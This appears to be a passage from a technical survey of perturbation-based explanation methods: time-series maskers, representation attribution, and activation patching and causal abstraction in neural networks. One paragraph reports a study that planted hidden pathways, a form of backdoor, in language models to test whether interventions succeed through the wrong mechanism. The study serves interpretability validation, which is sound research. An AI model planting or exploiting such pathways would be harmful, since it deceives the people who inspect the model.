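
TimeX++'s generator receives the whole recording, including the readings that the mask removes. In the example where the tenth reading sets the label, suppose the mask keeps only the third. The generator can still use the tenth reading to produce a suitable replacement for it. The classifier then returns the original label and the generated recording looks normal, even though the mask has highlighted a reading that had no effect. Freezing the classifier's weights doesn't prevent this, because the generator can learn to produce values that the classifier already associates with the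 label.

Only the reference distance discourages such copying, and only weakly. A heart trace has 360 readings, so moving one of them by 2 units adds 4/360, or about 0.011, to L_dr, and moving ten adds about 0.11. A confident change of label can raise L_LC by as much as 0.69, and both losses have a weight of 1. The total loss can therefore be lower when the generator restores the evidence than when the mask keeps it.

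The ablation that removes the reference distance fits this account. Without it, the generator can copy the recording, which satisfies the label and distribution terms under any mask. The extractor then has no basis for selecting one reading over another, and the scores fall sharply on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of a reference to generate from, but copying seems a more specific explanation.

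When the reference distance is used, the copying can't be complete, because the masks find planted signals too well for that. It is unclear how much copying remains. One could check by giving the trained generator random masks of the same size. If the classifier still returned the original labels as often, the generator would be supplying the evidence.

A generator is safer if it receives only what the mask keeps. Qin and colleagues do this in DoRaR, where the generator receives the selected features and the gaps are filled with background values from the training data. This prevents direct copying, but the generator trains together with the selector, so the two could still learn a shared code. For example, a single pixel near the top might cause the generator to draw a complete 0.

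DoRaR guards against this with a second generator that tries to rebuild the image from the features the selector did not choose. Training rewards the selector when the chosen features preserve the prediction and penalises it when the remaining ones do too. A one-pixel code would be penalised because almost the whole digit would remain among the unchosen features. However, if either of two patches is enough for the prediction, the selector has to choose both to avoid the penalty, even though one would be sufficient.

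Even a restricted generator can restore what the mask removed, which is a general problem with good infill. If a mask removes the QRS complex from a heart trace, the generator has to draw a new one to make the trace realistic, and it draws whichever shape usually accompanies the kept readings. The result can be realistic and label-preserving while showing only that the kept readings predict the removed evidence, not that the model uses those readings.

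### Methods since TimeX++

In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues extended TimeX++ to counterfactuals, changes that make the classifier give a different label. A generator proposes an edit E, and the mask limits where it applies:

X̃ = X + M · E

Readings outside the mask stay unchanged, so the generator can't alter evidence there. This makes the result easier to interpret than a fully generated recording. On heart traces, edits to about 8% of the readings produced the target label 85% of the time. CoMTE, an older method that copies in stretches of real recordings, always produced the target label but had to replace every reading. The generator's edits changed fewer readings but were larger, with a mean squared change of 0.767 against CoMTE's 0.380, so they may produce unusual heartbeats.

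A successful edit in Zheng and colleagues' method seems to show that one mask contains enough readings to change the label, not that a mask trained for attribution was right. They say that successful edits causally verify the attribution, which would follow if both used the same mask. But their training procedure runs in either attribution or counterfactual mode, updates the extractor in both, and penalizes mask size more strictly for counterfactuals.

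*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, January 2026) replaces masks with a sparse autoencoder. An encoder describes each recording using a few active entries, or concepts, from a large learned dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds the recording from these concepts alone. Training requires the classifier to give nearly the same output for the rebuilt recording as for the original. To test a concept, one switches it off, decodes again and measures the change in the classifier's output. However, a concept could simply stand for the label, because the encoder computes each concept from the whole recording.

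Oublal and colleagues report that their method, TimeSAE, beats TimeX++, but the evidence is weak. On ETTh1, an energy dataset, its AUPRC was 0.741 against 0.719, a gap smaller than the error of 0.05 on each score. Their ablation on FreqShapes also gives the full method 0.741, well below the 0.891 that Liu and colleagues report for TimeX++. The ablation's faithfulness score matches the ETTh1 score too, so one of the datasets may be mislabelled. On all five datasets, removal changed the output more with TimeSAE than with TimeX++ (1.78 against 1.65 on heart traces, for example). But a larger change could also occur because switching off a concept produced a recording unlike any in the training data.

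*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) does not use a trained generator. It starts from the observation that the same pattern can mean different things in different surroundings. For example, a spike in a heart trace may be normal during exercise but not at rest. CoLaX learns typical short patterns and typical backgrounds, and uses both to divide a recording into candidate segments. It then removes segments, draws straight lines across the gaps and computes Shapley values from the original classifier's outputs.

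On heart traces, CoLaX had a higher AUPRC (0.741) than ShapeX, a related method (0.723), and TimeX++ (0.660). ShapeX scored higher on AUP (0.840 vs. 0.765) and AUR (0.696 vs. 0.674). CoLaX scored far higher than TimeX++ on four artificial datasets (0.933 vs. 0.368 on one of them), but two of these contain identical patterns whose relevance depends on context, which is the problem CoLaX was built to solve.

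CoLaX's straight-line replacement can't contain a copied heartbeat, as the output of TimeX++'s generator might, but it is a less realistic replacement for a QRS complex. CoLaX still scores higher on the heart traces, which is further evidence that realism has little effect on scores in this benchmark. The higher score doesn't establish which method is more faithful, because an explainer that never used the classifier also did well on the benchmark.

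## How can input features be credited for a hidden representation?

All the methods so far need a prediction to explain, including TimeX, which also matches distances between hidden representations. But many encoders don't make predictions. SimCLR, for example, learns from unlabelled photos by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same photo. It outputs a long vector in which no single entry stands for anything a user could name. An explanation therefore has to turn the vector into one number before it can credit any feature.

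### Label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, start from a classifier. One could compute importance scores for every class and add them up, weighting each class by its probability. They do the same with a representation, weighting each component by its own activation. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores. For these methods, the whole calculation reduces to explaining one function:

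g(x′) = G(x) · G(x′)

G(x) is the representation of the original input, which stays fixed, and x′ is the perturbed input. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. SHAP or integrated gradients can then treat g as if it were a class score.

If the underlying method has local accuracy, as SHAP does, the label-free scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the squared length of G(x) minus a base value.

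Suppose an encoder turns two inputs, x1 and x2, into the representation (x1, 3·x2), and the predictor returns label 1 if the first component is above 1/2. The input is (1, 1) and the replacement value is 0.

| Feature removed | Representation | Label | Inner product with the original | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 3) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| x1 | (0, 3) | 0 | 9 | 0.949 |
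| x2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.316 |

Label-free importance gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 9, which add up to 10, the squared length of (1, 3). Removing x2 moves the representation three times as far as removing x1, even though the label depends only on x1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating, reflecting or reordering the axes of the representation leaves the scores unchanged, as it should, since the axes have no fixed meaning. But shifting the representation can change the scores. If the encoder added 10 to the first component and the predictor raised its threshold by 10, every prediction would stay the same, but the scores would become 11 and 9.

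The inner product also misses features that keep a hidden unit switched off. Suppose the encoder had a third component, 1 − x2, which is 0 for the original input and rises to 1 when x2 is removed. Its weight in g is its original activation, 0, so x2 gets no credit for suppressing it. A perturbation that switches on inactive units changes the representation, though Crabbé and van der Schaar consider it reasonable for those units not to count.

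They tested the scores on three encoders, for handwritten digits, heart traces and small photographs, by replacing the highest-scoring features and measuring how far the representation moved. It moved sharply with the first few replacements, and much further than when random features were replaced. Label-free integrated gradients did best on all three encoders. The scores evidently identify features that the encoders respond to, although the test can't show whether those features matter to any later use of the representation.

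A second experiment compared digit encoders trained for different tasks: reconstructing an image, removing noise, filling in missing parts, and classification. The correlations between their importance maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The maps from the classifier, the only encoder trained with labels, correlated with the others about as strongly as the others did with each other. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the representations aren't interchangeable. They didn't compare encoders trained for the same task, so some of the disagreement could come from random differences in training.

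Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, instead compute a separate map for each component and then combine the maps. Positive and negative scores can cancel in a plain average, so they also offer the average absolute score and the variance. Looking at the separate maps may not help much. Crabbé and van der Schaar found single-component maps hard to interpret even in encoders they trained with the aim of giving each component its own meaning.

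### RELAX

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023), in *RELAX*, adapt RISE to representations. They apply random masks to an image and replace RISE's class score with the cosine similarity between the masked and original representations. With N masks M_1, …, M_N, the score of pixel u is

importance(u) = (1/N) · Σ_i cos(G(x), G(x·M_i)) · M_i(u)

In the two-feature example, averaging over all four masks gives x1 a score of 0.33 and x2 a score of 0.49, so RELAX also ranks x2 first. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that direction carries most of the meaning in a network, but length can also matter in the example because the predictor uses a threshold.

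They used 3,000 masks per image and say that this keeps the error in a pixel's score below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their theorem requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000, it guarantees only that the error is below 0.03 with the same probability, which could matter when two regions have similar scores.

RELAX can show differences between encoders that no class score would reveal. In a photograph with one bird in front and another behind, an encoder trained with labels and two self-supervised encoders, SimCLR and SwAV, all relied on the front bird. SimCLR made little use of the second bird, while the other two gave it more weight.

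The quantitative evidence for RELAX doesn't establish that its explanations are faithful. For SimCLR on a standard set of photographs, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on an object 85.2% of the time, compared with 75.9% for plain gradients. In a user study, 13 people chose their favourite explanation for each of ten images, and RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes. Both results measure plausibility. The test meant to measure faithfulness changed the highlighted pixels and recorded how an AlexNet classifier responded. AlexNet is a different network from the encoders, so the test couldn't show whether the explanations were faithful to them.

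RELAX also reports an uncertainty for each pixel, based on how much the similarity varies among the masks that keep it. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues object in *REPEAT* (2024) that this uncertainty doesn't tell a user whether the pixel is important. If any score above 2 counts as important, pixels scoring 5.6 ± 1.2 and 5.6 ± 0.1 are both safely above the threshold, even though their uncertainties differ.

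REPEAT runs RELAX ten times and records how often each pixel passes a threshold. But its formula also multiplies each pass by the pixel's score relative to the highest score in the image. A pixel that passes every time with half the top score therefore gets p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, p(1 − p). This seems to defeat the purpose of repeating the runs, since all ten agreed that the pixel passes.

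### Resembling one set of examples more than another

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) object in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* that RELAX and label-free importance can compare an input only with itself. A feature scores highly if removing it moves the representation away from the original in any direction, even towards noise. Users more often want to know why a picture resembles dogs, or why it resembles dogs more than cats.

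COCOA uses two sets of examples, a corpus and a foil. The function it explains is the perturbed input's average cosine similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. Any method that can explain a class score can explain this difference.

In the two-feature example, suppose the corpus has the representation (1, 0) and the foil has (0, 1). The original input's contrastive similarity is 0.316 − 0.949, or about −0.63. Removing x1 lowers it to −1, and removing x2 raises it to 1. So x1 makes the input resemble the corpus and x2 makes it resemble the foil, a difference that neither earlier method shows.

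Lin and colleagues tested COCOA with insertion scores, which tracked the probability that a classifier using the representation gave to the corpus's class. The table gives the results with RISE as the attribution method.

| Encoder and images | Image's class | Random order | RELAX | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet | same as the corpus | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.456 |
| ResNet, X-rays | same as the corpus | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
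| ResNet, X-rays | different from the corpus | 0.406 | 0.330 | 0.590 |

RELAX did worse than random on the last row because it restores the features that make an image look like itself, and in that row the image belongs to a different class from the one used for scoring. This is hardly a failure, since RELAX isn't given examples of the scoring class. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, though COCOA still has the advantage of those examples. COCOA also scored highest on ImageNet pictures from a different class than the corpus, but its score of about 0.001 has little practical meaning.

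CLIP represents pictures and captions in the same space, so the corpus can be a caption. Lin and colleagues located the bee in a picture of a bee and a flower by comparing "a photo of a bee" with a similar caption for the flower. Label-free importance highlighted scattered regions in most of their pictures. They acknowledge that COCOA can't explain resemblance to a corpus that the model has learned nothing about. But it still returns scores, so a user needs other evidence that the encoder can recognise the corpus.

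Label-free importance, COCOA and an ordinary class score differ mainly in the direction along which they measure the representation. Label-free importance uses the input's own representation. COCOA scales every representation to length 1, then uses the average corpus direction minus the average foil direction. An ordinary class score uses the learned weights of a linear classifier. Label-free importance therefore explains an imaginary classifier whose weights equal the input's representation, and there is no particular reason a real classifier would have those weights.

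### Internal faithfulness

For networks with a predicted label, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, want an explanation to be faithful to the hidden layers as well as the prediction. They call an explanation internally faithful if masking irrelevant input features removes irrelevant features from the hidden layers and doesn't create new ones there.

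Zhang and Mcmillan object to enforcing this by keeping the hidden activations close to their original values, because doing so discourages the removal of irrelevant features. If every activation must stay the same, an explanation can't remove any feature that affects the hidden layer, even one that is irrelevant to the prediction. In the two-feature example, removing x2 changes the representation from (1, 3) to (1, 0), which a matching requirement forbids even though an explanation of the label should leave x2 out.

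This objection seems right for explanations of a label. It doesn't apply to RELAX or label-free importance, which explain the representation itself, so x2 is relevant. It applies only partly to TimeX, which keeps the distances between recordings fixed rather than the activations themselves.

Zhang and Mcmillan's method, FEI, uses gradient descent to find five nested masks of different sizes that keep the class score high, then adds them up to make an importance map. This search can find masks that raise the score by switching on hidden units that the original image left off. FEI prevents this by clipping gradients, which means setting a hidden unit's gradient to zero when following it would push the unit the wrong way. Since Zhang and Mcmillan don't know exactly how a network encodes features, they tried four clipping rules, each meant to match a different aspect of the original activations.

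| Rule | What it tries to match | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Value matching (VM) | Exact values | Raising a unit already above its original value, or lowering one at or below it |
| Inactivated value matching (IVM) | Inactive values | Raising a unit already above its original value |
| Activated value matching (AVM) | Active values | Lowering a unit at or below its original value |
| Inactivated binary matching (IBM) | Whether a unit is on or off | Raising a unit that was originally off |

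For example, if a unit is at 0 for the original image and 0.2 for the masked one, every rule except AVM stops the search from raising it further. If the unit goes from 2 to 1, VM and AVM stop the search from lowering it further, but IVM and IBM do not.

FEI was tested on 1,000 ImageNet images. The preservation test removes the least important pixels first, so a higher score is better, while a lower score is better on the deletion test.

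| Method | VGG16: preservation | VGG16: deletion | ResNet34: preservation | ResNet34: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEI with IBM | 0.656 | 0.080 | 0.732 | 0.121 |
| FEI with AVM | 0.622 | 0.080 | 0.658 | 0.108 |
| FEI with VM | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.627 | 0.096 |
| FEI with IVM | 0.583 | 0.127 | 0.635 | 0.096 |
| FEI without clipping | 0.511 | 0.194 | 0.546 | 0.272 |
| RISE | 0.620 | 0.118 | 0.642 | 0.129 |
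| Extremal perturbation | 0.461 | 0.236 | 0.520 | 0.234 |

Every clipping rule improved on the version without clipping. IBM, which lets originally active units change, preserved the prediction better than VM, which is meant to hold every value in place. That fits the objection to matching activations, but VM had the better deletion score on ResNet34, and IVM did worse than VM on VGG16 although IVM blocks less. The scores therefore support clipping more clearly than they support any one account of what a hidden feature is.

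A test on a plain black image is more direct. The image contains nothing to explain, so if a search finds a mask that supports some class, that evidence must be an artifact of the search. Without clipping, the search succeeded every time on both VGG16 and GoogLeNet. With IBM, it succeeded 0.1% of the time on VGG16 and 0.3% on GoogLeNet. With AVM, which lets inactive units switch on, it succeeded 96.0% of the time on VGG16 but only 0.1% on GoogLeNet.

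Zhang and Mcmillan also tried to measure internal faithfulness by reconstructing the image from random noise. They raised the class score while clipping gradients according to the original image's activations. This recovered much of the original image, and VM gave the best reconstruction. But a good reconstruction includes the background, so the test favours the complete matching they had argued against. The result may also show that clipping can copy an image's structure into a map. When they randomised some of the network's weights, FEI's map still showed the outlines in the image, which they attribute to clipping in the early layers, where the weights were unchanged.

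None of these tests measures whether irrelevant hidden features disappear. The clipping rules mainly address the second requirement, that a perturbation create no new hidden features. That requirement is also the easier one to defend, since it allows an explanation to leave out whatever the prediction doesn't depend on.

### Explaining the representation or the label

The best reason to explain a representation is that sometimes there is no class prediction to explain instead. *MEDALLION* (2026), for instance, trains a network to reproduce a low-dimensional map of a dataset, then attributes each point's position to the original features. *HiLRP* (2026) takes an encoder's representations of a picture and its mirror image and attributes their similarity to the pixels.

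Explaining the representation can also reveal information that an explanation of the current label would miss. In the two-feature example, explaining the label would give x2 no credit. If x2 recorded a patient's sex, someone building another classifier on the same encoder would want to know how strongly the representation responds to x2.

Explaining the label makes sense because it is usually what the user asked about. A patient who wants to know why a model predicted a disease gains little from learning what else the encoder recorded. As with TimeX's loss, the size of a change in the representation can also be a poor guide to its importance for the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, with perfect accuracy on new data. Its last step treated both the same way, yet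 the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Inner products and distances in that layer would probably reflect mostly the easy feature, even though the network computes both equally well.

The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that this imbalance affects which features a model uses for a later classification task. A strongly represented feature may therefore be a risk for someone building on the encoder, even if the current classifier does not use it.

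Separate maps for each component are easier to reuse across tasks than a single label-free score. Bertolini and colleagues suggest combining the maps for a later task, weighting each according to how the task uses its component. With a linear attribution method and a linear class score, this gives the exact explanation for the new task. In the two-feature example, the map for the first component is (1, 0) and the map for the second is (0, 3). Each map is also the explanation for a classifier that uses only that component. The label-free scores of 1 and 9 can't be converted into either explanation without the separate maps. However, this approach requires storing a map for every component, and large encoders have hundreds or thousands of them.

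## Do perturbations inside the network reveal how it reaches its answer?

Attributing a hidden representation to input features shows which features affect it, but not how the rest of the network uses it. To study that, researchers change internal activations directly and observe the output.

Perturbing inputs can't reveal how a network reaches its answer, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. For example, networks A and B both implement the toy rule, but A's hidden representation is (x1, the larger of x2 and x3) and B's is (x1, x2 + x3). Each network then returns 1 if the first number in its representation is 1 and the second is at least 1.

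### Same answers, different mechanisms

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two ways of doing addition modulo p, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A lookup table stores separate scores for each pair of numbers, while a shared rule applies one set of scores to all pairs. Both can give exactly the same probabilities for every pair, but changing one entry in the table affects the output for one pair, while changing the shared rule affects the output for all of them.

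Lžičař counts the independent changes that each mechanism allows. With p = 5, there are 25 questions, each with five possible answers. Adding the same constant to all five scores does not change the probabilities, so each question allows four independent changes. The table therefore allows 100 and the shared rule allows 4. In general, the counts are p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for the shared rule.

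Trained networks gave the predicted counts, but so did untrained networks. The same trained network also gave either 100 or 4, depending on which changes the measurement allowed. So the count describes a hypothesis about the mechanism and can't be used to tell which mechanism a network has learned.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful written reasoning, proves that if two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in some family, no test that uses only those responses can tell them apart. This limit is almost true by definition, but it applies to interventions inside a network too.

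For example, swapping whole activations between runs can't distinguish A from B, because each network's output depends only on whether its second number is at least 1. Subtracting 1 from the second number does distinguish them at (1, 1, 1), where A's second number and output both fall from 1 to 0, while B's second number falls from 2 to 1 and its output stays at 1.

### Patching an activation by hand

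Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to change the answer in this context.

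Two more networks for the toy rule are small enough to patch by hand. They use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0.

- **Network C:** u = ReLU(2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), v = ReLU(2x1 + x2 + x3 − 3), and the output is u − v.
- **Network D:** a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), b = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1), c = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), and the output is a + b − c.

Both networks match the rule on all eight inputs. On input (1, 1, 1), C's hidden units are (2, 1) and D's are (1, 1, 1). On input (0, 1, 1), every hidden unit in both networks is 0. The table shows the effect of copying activations from the first run into the second.

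| Network | Copied units | Hidden state | Output | Does any input produce this state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | u | (2, 0) | 2 | no |
| C | v | (0, 1) | −1 | no |
| C | u and v | (2, 1) | 1 | yes |
| D | a | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| D | b | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| D | c | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | no |
| D | a, b and c | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | yes |

In D, copying only a restores the output exactly, and the resulting state is the one D normally computes for (1, 1, 0). In C, copying just one unit never restores the right output. Patching therefore reveals a difference between C and D that no input perturbation could.

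Researchers often summarise a patch by its recovery:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

The clean run here is (1, 1, 1) and the corrupted run is (0, 1, 1). *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips recovery to between 0 and 1. Unit u in network C has a recovery of 2, which clipping reduces to 1, the same as unit a in network D. Clipping hides the overshoot, which would have been a sign that C was in an impossible state.

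### Testing a hypothesis about the algorithm

A patch tests one component, but researchers usually want to test a whole account of what the network computes. Causal abstraction requires a simpler model to match the network under corresponding interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Asiaee writes this with two maps. One, τ, translates the network's internal state into the simpler model's variables, and the other, ω, translates an intervention i on the simpler model into one on the network. The requirement is

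τ(network's state after ω(i)) ≈ simpler model's state after i

Suppose the proposed algorithm computes w, which is 1 if x2 or x3 is 1, and outputs 1 if x1 and w are both 1. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on (1, 0, 0) but takes w from a run on (0, 1, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1. In network A, copying the second hidden number between the same two runs also gives 1. In network C, the hidden units are (0, 0) for both inputs, so copying them leaves the output at 0. C's hidden layer doesn't store w, even though C gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

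In a large network, a variable is often spread over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by learning a change of coordinates T, usually linear, and swapping some of the new coordinates:

h′ = T⁻¹[m·T(h) + (1 − m)·T(h_donor)]

This is the formula for masking an input, applied to a hidden representation h, with the donor run supplying the replacement values.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if T can be arbitrarily complex. Their result can't cover a layer like C's, which has already merged the inputs in question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this problem as a question of which operations on the network should count as evidence. It also reports that no pretrained large language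 model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps therefore seem a sensible default, but choosing them relies on an assumption about how networks store information that causal abstraction itself doesn't justify.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what each part of the network carries. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. If A's second number carries only w, then replacing its value in a run on (1, 1, 1) with its value from (0, 1, 0) should not change the output, and the output does stay at 1. The same hypothesis about unit u in C fails, because u is 0 for (0, 1, 0) and the replacement lowers the output to −1.

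Hypotheses that permit fewer swaps pass more easily. For example, the claim that A's second number records x2 and x3 separately is false, but it would pass because it permits swaps only between inputs that share both values.

### Which replacement, and in which direction?

Perturbing a hidden number also requires a choice between zeros, averages and sampled values. At (1, 1, 1), replacing the second hidden number with 0 makes both A and B output 0. Replacing it with its value on a random input leaves the output at 1 three times out of four in both. But its average over the eight inputs is 3/4 in A, a value that no input produces, and 1 in B, so replacing it with the average gives 0 in A and 1 in B. This makes the hidden number look important in A and irrelevant in B, although both networks use it in the same way.

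The result also depends on which run receives the patch. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, and noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run. Suppose the clean input is (1, 1, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 0, 0). Denoising A's first number gives the state (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0, so the number appears to have no effect. Noising it gives the state (0, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the same number appears to account for the whole output.

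Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) prove that the gap between the two effects is an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. They ranked the attention heads of several language models, which move information between words, by each effect. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the prompts differed by one word, but at only 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years. The interaction tends to grow as the clean and corrupted activations move further apart, so similar prompts give more consistent rankings.

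This interaction also explains why patching can miss backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when the main heads fail. Like a redundant input feature, a backup head appears unimportant while the main heads still work.

Patching one component at a time can leave interactions between components undetermined. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much this method can miss in an idealised case where each component's output is a linear function of the earlier ones. A cubic formula in two activations has ten coefficients, and single patches determine only seven combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five components, 71.4% is undetermined.

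In real language models of up to 9 billion parameters, single patches always had some sensitivity to these cubic terms. But in 171 of 185 runs, the mean-square signal from the predicted interaction was over ten times larger when both components were patched together than when only one was patched.

Kadu and colleagues also directly tested one connection in GPT-2 as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Single patches therefore seem reusable for that connection, though Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

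### Activations outside their usual range

Network C's state (2, 0) is a small example of a common problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, taking one coordinate from (1, 0) and the other from (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also measured how three popular methods, including DAS, shift activations away from natural ones.

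Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. An intervention is more worrying if it produces the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes turns a class-B representation into class A, as intended. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the whole score comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input.

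In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but unusual activations could switch them on. Liu and Chen could also turn the pathways off, so they knew which of 1.4 million interventions had succeeded only because of a planted pathway.

Distance from natural activations predicted false successes poorly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified them with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the false successes were often closer to natural activations than the real ones were. This counts against the check in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that labels a patch harmful if the activation is far from normal and the effect is large. The library uses a different distance measure, but Liu and Chen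 found that measure inconsistent. Patching a component that truly drives the answer will also have a large effect.

Liu and Chen's own test limits later units to their ranges in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was at least 0.82 when a planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

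Searching for an intervention makes the problem worse, as it does for input masks. When DAS was trained with the more visible pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS had to avoid the directions that carry most of the ordinary signal, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement seemed to depend heavily on such activity. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed in range, so the low rates can't rule out pathways of that kind.

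### Checking internal explanations against the original model

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network's internal features contribute to a later feature or to the output. Researchers build one by replacing parts of the network with transcoders, which use fewer and more interpretable features at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this replacement model behaves like the original only on the input being studied, because it includes error corrections computed for that input. A graph can therefore describe the replacement model exactly but still be wrong about how the original would respond to a change.

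Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested this in *DifFRACT* on 86 graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For each graph, they removed each of 30 influential features in turn in the original generator and measured how much the other 29 changed, which gave 870 pairs per graph. The predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. *DifFRACT* cites a correlation of 0.72 from a related test on a language model.

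These correlations show that the graphs contain information about the original model. But the test compares only the sizes of effects, so it would not detect a graph that showed one feature promoting another when it actually suppresses it. A more complete graph also does not necessarily predict the effects of interventions better. Features accounted for 84% of the quantity to be explained in the text graphs and 46% in the image graphs, yet the text graphs predicted the effects of removal less well.

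Researchers often report a fidelity score from a limited sample and may stop testing when it looks good. Asiaee addresses this with certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first specifies which inputs and interventions the score averages over, then computes confidence bounds that stay valid however often they are checked.

In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer, then swapped activations between images. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The simplified network was the same in both cases, so a fidelity score means little without the distribution of interventions used to measure it.

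For GPT-2's name task, restoring a group of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and 357 tests certified a recovery of at least 95%. But restoring a group of three heads recovered 96.4%, so high recovery doesn't establish which group is the mechanism. Asiaee likewise notes that the method certifies an estimate without showing that the chosen explanation captures the causal structure.

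### Is the extra access worth it?

Interventions inside a network can rule out mechanisms that input perturbations cannot, as the swap ruled out w in network C's hidden layer, but they rarely leave only one candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could align with the same network.

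Perturbing a network's internals can take a lot of computation. Removing connections one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 and about a million in the larger models it studied. Gradient approximations need less computation but add another source of error. One of Mazur and colleagues' graphs took about 40 minutes on a high-end processor, and it explained a single feature at one position and one step of image generation. It also treated the attention patterns as fixed, so it couldn't explain why the model attended where it did.

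Like TimeX, all these methods need access to the model's internals. For a borrower who wants to know which entry in a credit file to correct, changing the entries and rerunning the model is more useful. Internal interventions make more sense for a developer who plans to remove or edit part of a network, because the developer can test that exact change on the original model.

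## How are perturbations chosen for language models?

Changing one word in a prompt is harder than changing one entry in a credit file, because the surrounding words depend on it. A word can't be faded gradually, as a pixel can be faded to grey, and deleting it may break the grammar or reverse the meaning of what remains. Language models also write long answers instead of choosing one label, so researchers have to decide when two outputs count as the same.

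### One sentence, five edits

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The ferry does not run on Sundays" and asks whether there is a ferry on Sunday, and the model answers "No". In the table, a blank stands for a mask token, a placeholder that marks a missing word.

| Edit | Resulting sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Sundays" | The ferry does not run on. | Ungrammatical |
| Delete "not" | The ferry does run on Sundays. | Makes the opposite claim |
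| Mask "not" | The ferry does ___ run on Sundays. | The model may not know the token, or may guess the word |
| Rewrite the day | The ferry does not run on Mondays. | Adds a new fact |
| Rewrite with the same meaning | There is no Sunday ferry. | Removes no information |

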